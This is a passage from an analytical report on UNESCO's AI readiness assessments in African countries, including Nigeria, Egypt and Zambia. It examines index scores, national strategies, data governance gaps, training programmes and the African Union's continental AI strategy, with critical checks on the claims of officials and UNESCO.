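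Nigeria ranked first in Africa on the responsible AI index but scored only 45.93 out of 100 overall, against an African average of 21.79 (Idowu, 2026, *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa, 38th Globally in Responsible AI Index*). It scored highest on trust and safety, at 63.45, and lowest on AI use in public services, at 23.65.

The size of Nigeria's climb is less reliable than its position. The country scored only 7.21 on the responsible AI index and came 80th in 2024, according to the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy's *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa on Latest Global AI Ranking Index*. A change in how the researchers scored countries may explain some of the sixfold rise in two years. The Oxford Insights index did change its method. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, but for 2025 Iida and colleagues adopted a broader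 question, with 69 indicators and six pillars. Some of Nigeria's rise to 72nd place could come from the new method, which gives credit for policies that the old question left out.

The indices are more useful for checking officials' diagnosis at the launch. Tolba's point about infrastructure matches the Oxford Insights results, which show weaknesses in AI infrastructure and in basic digital and energy systems, according to Telegraph.ng's *Nigeria ranks 72nd globally in 2025 government AI readiness index*. Both indices also show low use of AI in government, so the civil service's new platform looks like an early step.

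Tolba's view that regulation is not a bottleneck is more debatable. Nigeria has a 2023 data protection law, which bans decisions about people based solely on automated processing, and a 2025 directive with further safeguards for children's data, but it has no comprehensive AI law. *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress*, from Media Rights Agenda, which campaigns on these issues, calls for such a law, with independent oversight and more openness about automated decisions. The two views are partly about different things, since rules that are adequate for an investor may not help a citizen who wants to challenge an automated decision and finds that no independent body oversees the system.

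### Too late for the strategies, in time for the training

The council published Egypt's second strategy before the assessment began, so the assessment could not shape its text. Talaat said the findings would feed into the strategy's second phase, and Middle East AI News also describes the recommendations as going into the strategy. They can only affect how the strategy is carried out or a later revision. The strategy runs until 2030 and leaves much undecided, including the form of the new regulator, so the assessment could still have an influence.

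Egypt's open data policy probably did not result from the assessment. Officials were already presenting the policy as progress at the launch, which suggests that work on it began well before, though the government might have seen drafts of the assessment by then. There is also no sign that the data protection centre resulted from the assessment. On regulation, the assessment seems to have confirmed a priority the government had set for itself.

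Nigeria's case is harder to judge because the assessment overlapped with work on the strategy. Officials could have read the draft assessment in August 2025, while the strategy was still being developed, but there is no evidence that they changed the strategy in response. The fibre network and the training programme were already government policy when the final report arrived. The minister's newest idea, a National AI Trust, also came before the launch. Whitehead (2026) reported it on 19 June in *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust*. By late 2026 the Nigerian government had not attributed any law, budget or policy to the assessment.

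The clearest practical result in both countries is training for civil servants. In Egypt, UNESCO ran a three-part AI course between March and May 2026 as part of the readiness programme, according to AI Spectrum India's *UNESCO Trains Egyptian Civil Servants in Responsible AI Governance* (2026). In Nigeria, UNESCO had already trained more than 400 civil servants in six states by the time of the launch. The EU supported the work in both countries. The training addresses a need that the Egyptian assessment listed among its priorities, but UNESCO provided the courses itself, so they show what the programme delivers rather than any change in a government's plans. 400 people is also a small number for a country of Nigeria's size, where the federal and state governments would all need staff able to judge the AI systems they buy.

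## How Khodeli and UNESCO describe Africa's gaps and the help it needs

Khodeli has said very little in public about the African assessments, and he made his one clear statement, about Zambia, before that country's assessment began. UNESCO's documents are therefore the main source for its view of Africa's needs. UNESCO gives most weight to data governance, meaning the laws, institutions and practices that govern how a country collects, protects, shares and uses data. It also describes unequal internet access, a shortage of skills and weak research funding.

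### Khodeli on Zambia

Khodeli spoke with Larry Mweetwa, a director in Zambia's technology ministry, in the first half of 2025, during a ministerial meeting on science diplomacy at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. He said UNESCO would help Zambia assess its AI readiness, which would take experts four months, according to Efficacy News' *UNESCO Partners with Zambia to Assess AI Readiness for Sustainable Development*. Khodeli called the study "not just an exercise in ranking" and said it would help identify Zambia's specific needs and the gaps in its AI strategy. He also invited Zambia to join an international network of authorities that supervise AI, according to Efficacy News' *Zambia Strengthens Global Science Diplomacy and AI Collaboration with UNESCO*.

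UNESCO advertised for a consultant to lead the Zambia assessment only in February 2026, in its *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM)* (2026). Zambia had already launched its national AI strategy in November 2024, according to Research ICT Africa's *Decoding Zambia's National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*. That strategy expires at the end of 2026, so the assessment will mainly be useful for the next one.

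The delay gave Zambia a newer method: by June 2026 UNESCO had chosen the country to pilot a revised version, RAM 2.0. Experts met in Lusaka for two days to discuss it, according to Lusaka Times' *RAM 2.0 consultation to guide ethical, inclusive AI for economic growth* (2026). Abdul Lamin, who heads UNESCO's regional work in the social and human sciences, warned there that having a strategy does not mean a country's institutions are ready. Lamin said a country also needs regulation, infrastructure, research, skills, safeguards and bodies to govern AI. Lamin argued that much of an assessment's value lies in bringing officials, researchers, companies, civil society, young people and the media together. That may be true, but this benefit is harder to check than whether a government has carried out a recommendation.

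Khodeli's other recorded remarks are more general. In February 2024, shortly after UNESCO's AI ethics forum in Slovenia, he said in an interview for UN News' *How to develop 'ethical AI' and avoid potential dangers* (2024) that all peoples should share fairly in the results of science, and that countries of the global south should take part in discussions about governing AI. He did not mention Africa or the assessments. UNESCO's *WSIS Action Lines C10* lists him on a 2023 panel about putting the Recommendation into practice, but the listing does not show what he said.

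### The gaps UNESCO considers common

UNESCO gives its fullest account in its 2025 submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. It describes one or more common gaps under each of the five dimensions, with examples from individual countries.

| Dimension | Gap | UNESCO's example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Unclear rules for sharing and managing data | Chile: ministries coordinate poorly on data quality and governance |
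| Social and cultural | AI systems and data that leave out women, rural people and speakers of local languages | Senegal: AI tools trained on data from urban, French-speaking regions failed elsewhere |
| Scientific and educational | Too few people with technical skills | South Africa: 15% of people have basic ICT skills and 5% advanced, against world averages of about 44% and 7.5% |
| Economic | Too little research funding to attract talent | Indonesia: research spending of 0.2% of GDP |
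| Technological and infrastructural | Unequal access to the internet and data centres | Kenya: 17% of rural people are connected, against 44% in towns; the nine data centres are mostly in Nairobi |

Only three of the five examples are African. UNESCO was summarising assessments from around the world and doesn't say how many African countries have each gap. It also leaves out the lack of rules for government purchases of AI, a prominent finding in Namibia, probably because the commission had asked about AI in science and innovation.

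The Senegalese example is the most useful because it shows how a gap in data makes tools fail in practice. Developers trained farming tools or environmental models on data from the regions where it was easiest to get. The tools then worked badly in the countryside and in local languages, and people trusted them less. UNESCO does not name the tools or give error rates, so the size of the problem is unclear. UNESCO also reports that women make up less than 30% of Senegal's students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. According to ITU, the Japanese-funded project for Africa and small island states had already focused especially on gender inequality and discrimination.

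Kenya's AI strategy cites a national internet penetration rate of 40.8% from the same assessment. Most Kenyans live in rural areas, so rates of 17% in rural areas and 44% in urban areas would give a much lower national average. The figures probably come from different surveys or years, but the urban-rural gap is real.

### Why UNESCO puts data governance first

UNESCO (2025) called strong data governance "a foundation for ethical AI in Africa" in a background paper for a February 2025 online working session on Flagship Programme 4, its technology programme for Africa. UNESCO wrote the paper for its university chairs and partners, to start a discussion, and did not argue the point at length.

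A health ministry that wants to use AI needs data from hospitals and often from other agencies. If nobody has settled who may share which records, and under what safeguards, the agencies cannot share them quickly and securely. According to the submission to the UN commission, UNESCO found this problem consistently across the assessments and linked it to weak AI policy and legislation. UNESCO recommends a single framework across sectors that covers secure sharing, data quality and ethics.

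The findings on data in Kenya and Namibia support this. But data governance can't be the only foundation in countries such as Nigeria and Namibia, where infrastructure is also weak, because a good data law does little for a school without power. UNESCO accepts this to some extent, since the paper also calls broadband in underserved areas essential, along with digital literacy and work against misinformation.

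UNESCO asked African countries about their needs before it had an assessment method. In February 2021, nine months before member states adopted the Recommendation, it published a survey of 32 African countries to establish their priorities and their needs for training and support, according to IFACCA's *Artificial intelligence needs assessment survey in Africa* (2021). Such a survey records what respondents believe they need, whereas an assessment team is supposed to attach documents to its answers. UNESCO discussed the results with African countries and noted that companies, universities and governments outside the continent were developing AI for their own use, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO launches Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa*. The 2025 paper still lists "Africa AI needs and priorities", apparently this survey, among the sources for UNESCO's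 plans.

The paper's economic case is weaker than its account of the gaps. UNESCO writes that AI could contribute up to $1.5 trillion to Africa, or 6% of the continent's GDP. Both figures can be right only if Africa's GDP is $25 trillion. In Lusaka, a senior Zambian official cited African Development Bank projections of up to $1 trillion by 2035 and described that sum as nearly a third of Africa's current output. By that measure, $1.5 trillion would be about half of the continent's output.

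### How many countries, and which

In the February 2025 paper, UNESCO counted 22 African countries where it had deployed the method, 15 that had completed an assessment and nine more that were interested. It wants to cover all 54 of its African member states. (The African Union has 55 members because it includes the Sahrawi Republic, which does not belong to UNESCO.)

The 22 countries almost certainly include the 15, which would leave seven studies in progress at that time. The nine interested countries bring the total to 31. The other 23 had not started a study or, as far as UNESCO reported, asked to start one.

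UNESCO gave its latest, higher total in its submission for the UN commission's meeting in November 2025, which referred to "28 RAM assessments in African countries" without specifying whether they were finished. The 28 probably include unfinished assessments. If all were complete, UNESCO would have finished 13 in well under a year, and several, including Nigeria's, were moving far more slowly than that. It is much more plausible that the number of countries that had begun an assessment rose from 22 to 28.

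"Completed" is also imprecise, because UNESCO can count a study as complete before the public can read it. UNESCO gives totals in both documents but doesn't list the countries. Other sources identify 16 countries.

| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Results launched or published | Angola, Egypt, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria, South Africa |
| Findings cited by UNESCO | Senegal |
| Draft reviewed at a validation workshop | Malawi |
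| Launched or in preparation | Ghana, Zambia |
| Begun or planned; current stage unclear | Botswana, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Zimbabwe |

UNESCO says Senegal and Morocco were among the first four countries in a project with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity. The African Observatory on Responsible AI was to assess nine of the others.

Three of the countries show how differently the work can go:

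- **Ghana** launched its assessment twice. UNESCO's Carl Ampah spoke about data, infrastructure and digital literacy at a first event, apparently in 2024, which TechAfrica News' *Ghana Launches AI Readiness Assessment for Ethical AI Use with UNESCO Collaboration* describes. The second launch was on 27 November 2025, as reported by Acquah (2025), in *Ghana, UNESCO launch ethical AI readiness assessment*.
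- **Malawi** has taken its draft through validation and intends to use it for a national AI strategy, according to ITWeb Africa.
- **Mozambique** appears in Gaiseb's list of southern African countries assessing their readiness, but it is unclear whether its report has come out.

Ghana could have entered UNESCO's count in either year, depending on which launch UNESCO treats as the start.

### Training, advice and experts

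Fifteen countries had finished their assessments, and in the February 2025 paper UNESCO promised to keep helping them carry out their recommendations. It also named three programmes under Flagship Programme 4: African Women in AI, AI and the Rule of Law, and Youth Coding.

The courses for officials in Egypt, Nigeria and Kenya are the best documented part of this support. UNESCO has also pledged training for people who work in the courts. CoinGeek's *UNESCO pushes AI for development in Africa* links this pledge to concern that judges and prosecutors could violate human rights if they use AI without proper training. Such training is already needed in Morocco, where courts began using AI in 2024 to transcribe rulings and do research. An error in a transcript can affect an appeal, so judges have to know when to check AI transcripts.

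UNESCO has started a programme that brings AI into classrooms in Benin, Burundi, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal, and that includes translating digital learning materials into local languages. The translations address part of the language problem UNESCO described in Senegal, but they do not create the local-language data that developers lack. In April 2025, Rita Bissoonauth, who directs UNESCO's liaison office to the African Union, and other UNESCO officials called for AI to be included in primary and secondary curricula across the continent, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO officials call for inclusion of AI in Africa's school curricula* (2025).

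Governments can also ask for individual advice from AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a UNESCO network of more than 100 experts from over 30 countries who help with policy and legislation. This could help a ministry that has an assessment but no one who has drafted an AI law. UNESCO does not report how many of the experts are African or how many African governments have used them.

In September 2025 UNESCO and South Africa, which then held the G20 presidency, also launched a Technology Policy Assistance Facility and an AI in Africa Initiative. At the launch conference, the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, welcomed the initiative's emphasis on making legal, ethical and technical rules fit together. It credited the African Union with developing the initiative, while UNESCO lists it as part of its own work with the G20. Both accounts could be true,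 but it is somewhat unclear who will be accountable for the results.

### The African Union's strategy

African governments agreed on a continental AI strategy in Accra in July 2024. According to CIPIT, the African Union wanted a harmonised approach while several members, including Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal, already had their own strategies. The African Union's *DCP Keynote Statement G20 Africa AI Summit* describes the strategy as a set of principles to make AI serve African development priorities while protecting people's rights and dignity. UNESCO's summary focuses more on what governments should do, which is to address risks, invest in skills and cooperate.

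The strategy divides the risks into four categories, one of which is environmental. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input*, this category covers data centres' growing demand for energy and water, and the danger that African countries become a dumping ground for used equipment. UNESCO's list of common gaps includes neither. A government that followed only that list could build the data centres it lacks without planning for the power and water they use.

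UNESCO helped produce the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024). The *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) acknowledges UNESCO's technical and financial support, and the final text names five UNESCO contributors, including Khodeli. It also names Rachel Adams, who leads the Global Center on AI Governance, the centre behind the nine assessments in southern and eastern Africa. Agreement between the strategy and the assessments is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached the same conclusions.

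UNESCO writes that it drew on the 28 assessments to support both the strategy and its implementation framework. It can't have drawn on all 28 for the strategy, because the Union adopted it in July 2024 and UNESCO had deployed the method in only 22 African countries seven months later. The assessments could have informed the implementation framework.

### How outside findings compare

A 2025 review of AI policy in 20 African countries found that funding was weak and that ethical language was not backed by enforcement. A digital rights study of 14 countries found that none had a law specific to AI. Kenya, Namibia and Nigeria also lack such a law, even after their assessments.

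Weak enforcement is a more serious finding than the missing laws. Data protection laws like Kenya's and Nigeria's already cover some automated decisions, and a new AI act would have little effect if regulators lacked the staff to apply it.

UNESCO's officials acknowledge the general problem. Lamin's warning in Lusaka was partly about it, and in September 2026 UNESCO's deputy director-general, Asa Regner, said that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). In response, UNESCO offers legislative advice and a network of supervisory authorities, which Khodeli invited Zambia to join. These could help an existing regulator, but only its own government can give it a budget or legal powers.

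UNESCO's answer on funding is less complete. In the submission it calls for targeted investment in researchers and data scientists, but it mostly offers governments training and advice. It was also still looking for money to assess the nine interested countries.

Outside observers have raised some concerns that an assessment cannot fix. A moderator from the internet policy organisation CIPESA opened the IGF session *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025) by warning that poor governance could deepen inequality, weaken democracy and make countries more dependent on foreign technology. UNESCO had also raised the risk of dependence with its 2021 survey. A national roadmap can reduce this dependence somewhat, for example through local data centres, but ministries in countries such as Zambia and Namibia do not decide how the large AI companies build their models.

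UNESCO's supporters sometimes claim more for this work than the evidence supports. The official who led UNESCO's work on the Recommendation wrote in the Mail & Guardian that the Recommendation was already guiding national strategies in more than 70 countries. In its submission, UNESCO makes the much weaker claim that "over 70" countries are carrying out assessments. Zambia wrote its strategy, and Egypt its second strategy, before their assessments started.

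Amugongo objected in The Namibian that repeated diagnostics end up as "shelf documents", and that OpenAI had built ChatGPT without a readiness assessment. The comparison with OpenAI is poor, since a company doesn't have to write a country's data protection law. The worry about shelf documents is harder to dismiss. The best reply in UNESCO's submission is the example of Chile, which passed a cybersecurity law, set up an agency to enforce it and relaunched its open data portal after its assessment. UNESCO does not show that the assessment caused these steps, and it gives no comparable African example.
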